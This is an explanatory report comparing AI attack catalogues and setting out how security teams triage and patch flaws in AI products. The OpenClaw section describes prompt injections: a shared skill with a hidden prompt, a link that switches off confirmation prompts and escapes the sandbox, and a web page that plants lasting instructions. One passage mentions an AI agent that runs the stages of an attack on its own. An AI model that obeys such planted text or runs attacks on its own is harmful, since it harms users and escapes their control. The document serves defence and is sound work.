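EC-Council gives a total of "170 techniques" without saying whether this includes sub-techniques. It almost certainly does, because otherwise the number of techniques would have more than doubled in nine months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, written by MITRE staff (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), credits a much longer project with only about 45 new techniques and sub-techniques combined. Comparing the 170 with September's 66, which excludes sub-techniques, gives an increase of 158 per cent, whereas the like-for-like increase is 52 per cent.

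Part of that increase comes from dividing techniques more finely. The September 2025 release notes list 15 new entries, eight of which are sub-techniques. "AI Agent Context Poisoning" (planting text that will influence an agent's later decisions) accounts for three entries: the technique itself, one version for the agent's memory and one for a single conversation.

More people are also contributing. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, says 14 techniques and sub-techniques in one update came from its collaboration with MITRE, which adapted them from Zenity's own catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations, including five banks, and describe new ways for outsiders to submit material. MITRE now publishes releases monthly.

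New attacks must also explain some of the growth, since attacks such as MCP tool poisoning were impossible before MCP existed. The number of case studies rose by 73 per cent between September 2025 and August 2026, faster than the number of techniques. That would be unlikely if MITRE were only splitting old entries. But many case studies describe researchers' demonstrations, so their growth doesn't measure how quickly criminals adopt new methods.

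### From four OpenClaw cases to a list of techniques

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that works on its user's own computer and accounts, often without asking before it acts. Users can extend it with "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that other people share. In a report of 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) analysed four cases that security researchers had published in the previous 16 days:

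- On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. He could read the login keys for connected services from the agent's configuration file, and could take full control of the container it ran in by typing requests into its chat window.
- On 26 January, researchers showed that a shared skill with a hidden prompt could run any code on a user's machine. By exploiting faults in the skill registry, they also got the skill more than 4,000 recorded downloads in an hour, which made it look trustworthy.
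- On 1 February, a researcher reported that a single click on a malicious link could take over the user's computer within milliseconds. The attack changed OpenClaw's settings so that it no longer asked for confirmation, then ran commands outside the agent's protected environment.
- On 3 February, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated a web page whose hidden text imitated OpenClaw's internal control markers. The agent ran a script that planted lasting instructions in its future prompts, and the attacker could then send it new orders from a remote server.

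MITRE calls these four cases "critical incidents", but all were researchers' findings or demonstrations, and the report names no victims. It gives a CVE identifier only for the one-click attack (CVE-2026-25253).

MITRE's analysts matched the steps of each case to ATLAS techniques and drew them as a graph to show which techniques several attacks shared. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these "chokepoint" techniques, because blocking one could interrupt several attacks. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, making the agent use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration.

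This is useful for setting priorities, though four cases are a small sample, and researchers choose attacks that make good demonstrations. MITRE lists mitigations as "still under investigation" for three of the techniques the attacks relied on most: changing an agent's configuration, using malicious links, and escaping from the protected environment to the host computer.

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw is better evidence that known techniques can be combined against a new product than that new techniques have appeared. MITRE says it discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", which is hard to reconcile with its finding in the same report that all the techniques had already been demonstrated or used elsewhere. The table of results doesn't mark which seven are new, and several of its entries, including changing an agent's configuration, had been in ATLAS since September.

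MITRE argues more convincingly for its broader conclusion that the most dangerous attacks on such agents may come from abuse of trust, settings and autonomy, and not from low-level bugs alone. An attacker can hide a prompt in a skill and get the agent to do the damage, without exploiting a bug in OpenClaw. OpenClaw's community has since drafted a *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which sorts threats to the agent, its messaging connections and its skill marketplace by ATLAS's categories.

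### OWASP's lists and NIST's taxonomy

OWASP publishes short lists of risks for application developers who have to decide what to protect first. Its list for language-model applications has had three editions in three years, the latest on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP released a separate list for agents on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors, including security researchers, user organisations and technology companies (OWASP, 2025).

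Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the language-model list covers models that are one component of an application, while the agent list covers models that use tools and memory and act on other systems. Many products need both lists.

Earlier editions of the language-model list relied on practitioners, who voted on the risks. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for a quarter. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP's project leaders told readers one noisy year of data shouldn't override the practitioners' judgement.

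That weighting matters most for prompt injection, which came first in the vote but wouldn't have made the top ten on the incident data alone. If OWASP scored each risk out of 10 on both measures, a risk with 10 in the vote and 0 in the data would get 7.5 overall. A risk with 10 in the data would need about 6.7 in the vote to overtake it.

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injections to a "defense effect", meaning that people work so hard to prevent them that few succeed. This may be partly right, but the low number can't establish it, because vulnerability databases would also contain few prompt injections if makers paid researchers for reporting them without publishing anything, as three did with Comment and Control, or if CNAs doubted that they were vulnerabilities. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections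 faster than models are learning to detect them, which seems inconsistent with a successful defence.

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the data, and OWASP placed it seventh. Invicti thinks that is too low, because an agent can act on a wrong answer. The data may exaggerate the risk, though, if the database of harms contains many news stories about chatbots' mistakes. "Unbounded consumption", which includes running up a victim's bill, rose the most, from tenth to sixth. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more access or freedom than its job requires, rose from sixth to third.

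NIST's taxonomy, published in January 2024 and revised in March 2025, gives researchers and writers of standards a common set of terms. It draws mainly on the research literature. It separates attacks on predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from attacks on generative ones, then sorts them by features such as the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, but doesn't rank them.

| Catalogue | Main purpose | How entries get in | Revisions |
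|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Describing attackers' methods step by step | Research, incidents and outside submissions, with a maturity label | Monthly |
| OWASP's language-model list | Setting priorities for developers | Practitioners' vote, with incident data since 2026 | Three editions from 2023 to 2026 |
| OWASP's agent list | The same, for agents | Expert research and review | First edition in December 2025 |
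| NIST's taxonomy | Common terms | Review of research | 14 months between editions |

### One attack in four catalogues

A hidden instruction in a stranger's email makes the travel assistant forward another customer's bookings. In ATLAS, this attack would be a chain of at least three techniques: indirect prompt injection, use of an agent's tool, and exfiltration (taking data out) through that tool. In NIST's taxonomy, it would be one indirect prompt injection whose goal is to compromise privacy.

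The same attack would fall under three entries in OWASP's language-model list: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. In its agent list, the only obvious match is "Agent Goal Hijack", which OWASP (2025) links to hidden prompts that made copilots leak data.

The catalogues classify the same incident differently. ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy classify what the attacker did, whereas excessive agency is a mistake by whoever built the assistant and exists even if nobody attacks. If the agency that runs the assistant limits its access to the bookings of whoever wrote the email, the injection that ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy describe may still happen, but the theft fails and most of the excessive agency is gone.

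The catalogues differ even more in their scope and in where they separate one technique from another. OWASP's list includes misinformation, which isn't an attack technique because it needs no attacker. OWASP treats a jailbreak as a kind of prompt injection, while ATLAS gives it a separate entry. Two companies using different catalogues could therefore report very different numbers of prompt injections after identical attacks.

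OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that matches its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, the CWE and OWASP's own list for agents. The appendix covers two NIST documents on managing AI risk, but not NIST's taxonomy of attacks. It refers to a fixed version of each framework, which keeps the references accurate. But ATLAS changes monthly, so the appendix will miss a growing number of techniques until OWASP revises it.

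### Late entries, interested contributors and thin evidence

Catalogues usually describe attacks after defenders have needed to know about them. The Postmark theft happened in September 2025, but its technique has a higher number than the techniques Zenity describes from ATLAS's first update of 2026. If MITRE numbers techniques in order, it added the entry at least several months after the theft. MITRE has responded to such delays by publishing monthly and issuing rapid reports on major events. The OpenClaw report came out six days after the last of its four cases, which is fast for a catalogue but slow compared with the first attacks on Langflow.

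ATT&CK has a similar problem with attackers who use AI, because an attack can fit its categories completely and still be new in an important way. Anthropic matched all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK's categories, but found no identifiers for the behaviour it considered most dangerous, such as an AI agent running the stages of an attack and changing its plan without human help.

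Vendors' contributions create a conflict of interest. Zenity helped to write ATLAS's entries on agents and tells buyers that security products are increasingly judged by whether they match ATLAS. Judging products this way favours companies whose products already detect the techniques they proposed. OWASP announced four new sponsors with its 2026 list, and two of them, WitnessAI and Evoke Security, work on securing agents (OWASP (2026)).

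Cunningham and Dotter argue that MITRE's members see the risks directly because they are early users of AI. This is a fair reason to include them, and the banks among them have no agent-security product to sell. The quality of a vendor's contributions varies, so readers can judge an entry more easily by its evidence than by who proposed it. Zenity, for example, based one technique on a published analysis of SesameOp, a backdoor that used an OpenAI service to receive commands. It illustrates another, "AI Agent Clickbait", with a hypothetical company whose agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's web page.

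A catalogue with many untested attacks could also distract defenders from real ones. MITRE's maturity labels address this well, because a team can use them to filter out techniques that have worked only in research. Omitting those techniques altogether would be a mistake, since indirect prompt injection was a research result before it was a flaw in Copilot. OWASP uses incident data to address the problem, but only a quarter of its ranking depends on that data, which has the gaps already described.

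Some critics accept OWASP's evidence but dispute its advice, which is to assume that the model will be fooled and design the system so that this can't do serious harm. Larry Maccherone, who runs the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that companies will respond by adding more approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it anew on every run, so companies should focus on detecting failures quickly and correcting them. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, replied in effect that permissions can stay fixed even when the model's behaviour varies. Hayes has the better argument for the travel assistant, because permissions that stop it from opening bookings also stop it from leaking them.

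The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. It suggests using ATLAS to think through how someone might attack a system. It rates ATLAS "Assess", which means that it is worth exploring but is not a recommendation to adopt it.

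## How security teams keep their knowledge current

How current a security team's knowledge needs to be depends on what the team will do with it. MITRE revises ATLAS every month, which is often enough for planning defences but much too slow for responding to a flaw that attackers use within a day. A team learns of a threat in time if it can act before an attack is likely.

A security team has to see a report, decide what to do and carry out the decision before attackers exploit the flaw. For the Langflow flaw of March 2026, attackers took under 20 hours. A team that saw the advisory after four hours, decided in two and installed the fix in eight would have had about six hours to spare. But if an advisory comes out at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours pass before the team starts.

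### The working cycle

A team can keep up by repeating six steps:

1. **List the AI components in use**, including the packages they depend on and the hosted models they call.
2. **Choose a few sources for each component.** Nobody can follow everything, and a source that covers Langflow well may never mention a hosted assistant.
3. **Filter what arrives.** Most reports concern products the team doesn't run.
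4. **Decide** how soon to act on the rest.
5. **Turn the finding into a change:** a patch, a new setting, a rule that detects the attack in the logs, or a test the team can repeat.
6. **Retire what is stale**, such as alerts for a product the team has removed or a filter for wording that no longer works on any model it uses.

Filtering has to be mostly automatic. VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records by 13 November, or about 316 a day. Spending five minutes on each would take about 26 hours of work a day.

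A reasonable choice of sources for three common components might look like this:

| Component | Sources | What the team can change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent builder on its own server | The maker's advisories, a package database such as OSV, and one list of exploited flaws | Version, exposure to the internet, stored keys, permissions |
| Open-weight model and its server | The same for the server, plus the model's page on the hub | Version, file format, network access, the model itself |
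| Hosted assistant | The provider's notices and one or two researchers' blogs | Connected data and tools, approval steps, the provider |

Security teams can review ATLAS and OWASP's lists less often, perhaps every three months, to check whether any new technique would work against anything they run.

The last step matters because old rules can cause false alarms, which take time away from real ones, and an outdated entry may convince the team that something is protected when it isn't. The step is easy to neglect because an old rule seems harmless. Giving every temporary rule an owner and an expiry date helps, because somebody then has to decide whether to renew it.

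### Inventories and repeatable tests

A team with a good inventory can tell within minutes whether it runs the product named in an advisory. Software can build much of the inventory by reading the files that declare a project's packages, then finding the other packages those need. A company might have LiteLLM on its machines only because another tool depends on it. CycloneDX, a common format for software bills of materials, has had fields for machine-learning models since 2023, so the inventory can also record which model weights a server loads and where they came from.

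Hosted services are harder to inventory because there may be no package to find. Someone has to record the provider, the model, and any reseller that requests pass through. The entry should also list the data and tools the assistant can reach.

Automated red-team tools, such as the open-source garak from NVIDIA and PyRIT from Microsoft, check a model's behaviour roughly as a scanner checks software versions. They send a collection of attacks to the team's own application, check each result and record how often each attack worked. The team can add a new attack the day a researcher publishes it, and rerun the whole collection whenever a provider changes the model or a developer changes the permissions.

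The number of runs matters because attacks on models succeed only some of the time. A team needs 74 independent runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works 4 per cent of the time. Even then, the tool tests only the attacks somebody has given it. A model used to judge the results can also make mistakes, so the best tests check for something concrete, such as whether a planted file reached an outside address.

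### KEV, EPSS and SSVC

A team that finds a relevant flaw must then decide how soon to act. Severity scores describe how bad an attack could be, and three other aids add information about whether attackers are using the flaw or are likely to use it.

CISA lists a flaw in its KEV catalogue only when it has evidence that attackers have used it. A listing is therefore a strong reason to act, but the lack of one is a much weaker reason not to, since the catalogue leaves out many flaws that attackers use. Entries depend on CVE identifiers, so an AI flaw without one can't appear in the catalogue, even if many attackers use it.

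The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST maintains, estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited in the next 30 days. If a team has 100 flaws with a score of 2 per cent each, it should expect attackers somewhere to use about two of them in that time. The score doesn't account for the team's own network, so a flaw with a low score may still be urgent on a server that strangers can reach. EPSS scores only published CVE records, so it doesn't cover a new jailbreak or a prompt injection that has no CVE number. NIST has proposed a related measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, which estimates the chance that attackers have already used a flaw, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026).

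Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree in which the team answers a few questions to arrive at an action instead of a number. Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* gives a general version of the questions: whether there is a public exploit or an active attack, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much control they gain, and how much the organisation's work and people's well-being would suffer. The outcomes include "Track", "Attend" and "Act".

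SSVC is the most useful of the three for an AI flaw that has no CVE record, because a team can answer its questions itself. It also makes some allowance for chance: CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* defines an exploit that gives an attacker only a low random chance of total control as giving partial control. The definition doesn't set a percentage, so analysts could disagree about an attack that works a quarter of the time.

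### CISA's directive of June 2026

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) turned a version of this tree into deadlines for US federal civilian agencies. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, "Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk", replaced two earlier directives, from 2019 and 2021. Each deadline depends on four answers:

- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue
- whether untrusted people can reach the affected system over a public network
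- whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them
- whether a successful attack gives total or only partial control

CERT/CC sets out all 16 combinations, which reduce to seven cases:

| In KEV? | Other answers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Total control, and the system is exposed or the attack is automatable | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Exposed and automatable, but partial control | 3 days |
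| Yes | Anything else | 14 days |
| No | Exposed, automatable and total control | 3 days |
| No | Exposed, and either automatable or total control | 14 days |
| No | Exposed only, or automatable but not exposed | 60 days |
| No | Neither exposed nor automatable | Next major upgrade or rebuild |

A flaw with any three of the four risk factors therefore has a three-day deadline. The Langflow flaw of March 2026 would have had that deadline from the start, because attackers could reach many Langflow servers, automate the attack and run any code. This is clearly better than waiting a week for CISA to list the flaw, but an agency that used all 72 hours would still have been exposed for at least 52 hours after the first attacks.

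Under *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes three of the answers for every CVE identifier, and each agency has to work out the exposure of its own systems. Agencies must continuously identify and tag everything they own that outsiders can reach, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The deadlines can change with the facts, so taking a server off the internet may give an agency more time.

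Agencies had to update their policies immediately and their processes within 60 days, and they must meet the new deadlines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for providers to adopt matching rules (FedRAMP, 2026). Other customers of a hosted AI service in the programme could also benefit, because they rely on the provider to install fixes.

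Earlier federal deadlines for fixing flaws averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Chris Butera of CISA said CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it thought agencies could meet that deadline. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1 per cent of flaws needed a fix within three days, and about 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade.

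Those proportions may not hold elsewhere. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them yet. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* also reports Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and that the median full repair took 43 days. A team that runs agent builders will probably have a higher proportion of three-day cases than most, because people often expose these products to the internet and the worst flaws in them let strangers run code.

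The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the directive's deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". More seriously, it says CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. Many attacks on AI products use one of these two kinds of flaw.

The directive is also much less strict about internal systems. A flaw that gives total control of an internal model server has a 60-day deadline if attackers can automate it and CISA hasn't listed it. CISA reasons that intruders already inside a network mostly use valid passwords and weak settings, which patches don't fix. That seems right as a general rule, but a gateway that stores model providers' keys deserves faster patching, because one intruder on the network could steal them all.

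### A worked example: three notices in one day

A fictional insurer runs Flowyard on a server that customers can reach. It also runs an open-weight model on a server called Modelbox, which only its office network can reach. Its staff use Deskmate, a hosted assistant that reads their email and shared files. The insurer isn't a federal agency but has adopted the directive's deadlines. At nine on a Tuesday morning its two security engineers find three notices:

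| Notice | Answers | Time the directive allows | The team's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowyard's maker announces that strangers can run code on the server, and releases a patch | Not in KEV; exposed; automatable; total control | 72 hours | Off the internet by 9:30, patched by 17:00 |
| CISA adds a Modelbox flaw to the KEV catalogue; a patch exists | In KEV; not exposed; automatable; total control | 72 hours, plus a check for intruders | Evidence copied and patch installed within 24 hours, report within 72 |
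| A researcher's blog shows hidden text in an email making Deskmate leak shared files | No CVE record | No deadline | Access to shared files off by 11:00, tests running the next day |

The engineers deal with Flowyard first because anyone on the internet can attack it. Once they take the server offline, it no longer counts as exposed, and the directive's deadline extends from three days to 60. They would be unwise to use the extra time, because customers want the service back and the deadline returns to three days, even for an offline server, if CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue. Before reconnecting the server, they search the logs for workflows that visitors supplied, in case an attacker exploited the flaw before they took it offline.

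None of the three aids gives the engineers a ready answer for Deskmate. If they score it by hand with the directive's table, they can rate it as exposed, because anyone can send an email, and the attacker's control as partial. The deadline is then 14 days if they judge that attackers can reliably automate the attack and 60 days if not. Both are far too long for a public attack that needs only an email. Deskmate's maker could also repair it at any time without telling anyone. The engineers therefore cut off Deskmate's access to the shared files, add the researcher's text to their tests, and run it 74 times before restoring access and again each week. They also write a rule that alerts them when Deskmate contacts an unfamiliar address.

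Modelbox takes the most work because the team has to find out whether an intruder is already in the system. The deadlines in CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, run from when the flaw enters the catalogue. An agency should decide within two hours whether it needs an investigation, and set up a way to communicate that doesn't rely on systems an intruder may control. Within 24 hours it should copy evidence, install the patch and begin to contain the affected systems, in that order, because anything held only in memory is lost when the machine restarts. Analysis follows between 24 and 48 hours, and a report is due by 72 hours.

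A larger company could do all this in parallel, but the insurer has only two engineers. They will have little time for anything else until Friday, so they need to decide in advance which routine work can wait.

### What practitioners report

The evidence on how practitioners follow attacks on AI is mostly indirect. In polling at the CVE Program's July forum, only 17 per cent of respondents said their main role was managing an organisation's vulnerabilities, and the organisers treated the poll as a trial for a broader survey.

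According to the CVE Program, automation had given participants only limited relief from the growing number of reports. Researchers were generally more positive about it, while open-source maintainers tended to report little reduction in manual work. Some participants said they were missing repair deadlines. Others spent time answering customers' questions, calming worried executives and dealing with exaggerated claims on social media. A few mentioned risks from their own use of AI, including prompt attacks, data leaks and immature AI libraries.

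In research by SANS, 60 per cent of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27 per cent reported breaches directly linked to such gaps, according to GlobeNewswire's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). These figures need some caution because SANS sells security training. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 87 per cent of executives named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk. That survey measures opinion, and the executives may have learned of the risk from news coverage.

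These figures don't show which sources a team reads, how soon it sees a report about an AI product, or what it does next. Researchers might learn more by picking one event, such as the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, and asking a few hundred affected companies when and from whom they first heard about it and how many hours they took to cancel their keys.

Conflicting advice may be part of the problem. Rob T. Lee of SANS says students who ask which AI security framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. In April 2026, OWASP, SANS, NIST and several other organizations formed MOSAIC, a group that aims to agree on basic definitions and connect existing guidance without writing another framework. Shared definitions would help a team combine its sources, but the team wouldn't receive the first report of an attack any sooner.

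### Sharing groups and the planned AI centre

Security teams receive some warnings privately before anyone publishes them. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a group, usually for one industry, whose members exchange details of attacks. A bank that finds an intruder on its agent builder can pass the attacker's addresses and methods to other members without announcing the break-in to its customers. New groups are still forming. AT&T and seven other American communications companies launched one in 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026).

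The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It assigned this to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber director. In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he didn't know when the ISAC would be ready (Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). It doesn't appear to have opened by early December.

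Palo Alto Networks supports the plan, but IT-ISAC, the information-technology industry's centre, argues for using the existing groups in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that answer, but it is probably right about attacks on software such as Langflow or Ray, because a hospital and a bank can run the same agent builder and each already has a group that could warn it. A separate centre would help most with attacks on models themselves, because the evidence is often in an AI laboratory's private logs and the affected customers are in every industry.

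On 14 July 2026 the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which AI developers, open-source projects and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate fixes for software flaws. Participation is voluntary, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). An official told reporters that engineers from industry and government check and rank the flaws so that people don't duplicate each other's scanning and fixes (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The White House didn't name the companies taking part.

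Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI systems find, most of which are in ordinary software, whereas the planned AI centre is meant to cover threats to AI's security. A company that runs Flowyard might benefit if a model finds a flaw in it, but would be unlikely to learn from Gold Eagle that thieves are hiding instructions in emails to AI assistants.

### Patching everything quickly, or choosing

The strongest argument for installing every fix at once, instead of using a decision tree to choose among them, is that choosing also takes time and can go wrong. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said some reports are so convincing, and take so long to check, that it may be easier to fix the supposed flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys pointed out at the July forum that a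 flaw may matter more in combination with others. A team that ranks flaws one at a time could put off fixing two minor ones that together let an attacker in.

CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik takes the opposite view. She told a security conference in August that security leaders should prepare to convince their superiors "that not patching something, ever, is an option". ITPro reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says teams are well past the point where they can simply patch faster. VulnCheck has a commercial interest here because it sells information that helps companies choose what to patch, but the forum participants who said they were missing their deadlines had no such interest.

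Events in the autumn of 2026 sharpened the disagreement. On 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA had given federal agencies until Thursday, only two days away, to address exploited PHP flaws, although the extent of successful attacks was unclear. According to ITPro, some experts later thought the danger had been overblown. In November, a series of outages disrupted work, travel and access to bank accounts. CNA (2026) reported on 18 November that the causes remained unclear, but that security experts and US officials thought hurried patching was probably a major factor. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works".

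Yuval Itzchakov, who co-founded a company that tests security by attacking it, gave CNA a plausible explanation. Companies install emergency patches within hours, often without full testing, and the patches change basic components that other software relies on. But nobody quoted in the report traced a particular outage to a particular patch. The officials may be right, but these outages alone are not yet enough reason for a team to change its policy.

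Outages could also increase simply because there are more fixes, even if no one is careless. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If each fix independently had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 6 per cent with 60 fixes and about 70 per cent with 1,200. The one in 1,000 rate is invented, and a company installs only the fixes for products it uses, but the comparison shows why a policy that worked in 2025 might fail in 2026.

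Delaying patches also carries risk. Before a breach at the FBI, a contractor apparently failed to apply a patch that would have secured Oracle's PeopleSoft software, according to ITPro. By the earlier estimate from VulnCheck's figures, patching on the day of publication instead of a month later would have covered another 15 per cent of the exploited flaws. That is enough to justify patching quickly on a server that strangers can reach, but probably not enough to justify testing and installing every fix in a hurry.

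Teams that run AI platforms have another reason not to install every update immediately: an update can itself be malicious. A company whose servers automatically installed each new LiteLLM release in March 2026 could have installed the code that stole its keys. Automatic updates could also have installed the malicious version of the Postmark MCP package. A team that waited a few days before installing routine releases would have had a better chance of hearing about the LiteLLM theft first.

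When the maker's advisory describes a flaw that strangers can reach, the security team should therefore disconnect the server or install the fix within hours, after a short test on a copy. It can hold ordinary releases for several days and install them on a few machines first. An agent builder is often easier to disconnect than a bank's payment system, because the business can usually manage without the agent builder for an afternoon. If it can't, the company needs a tested way to go back to the previous version before the next urgent advisory arrives.
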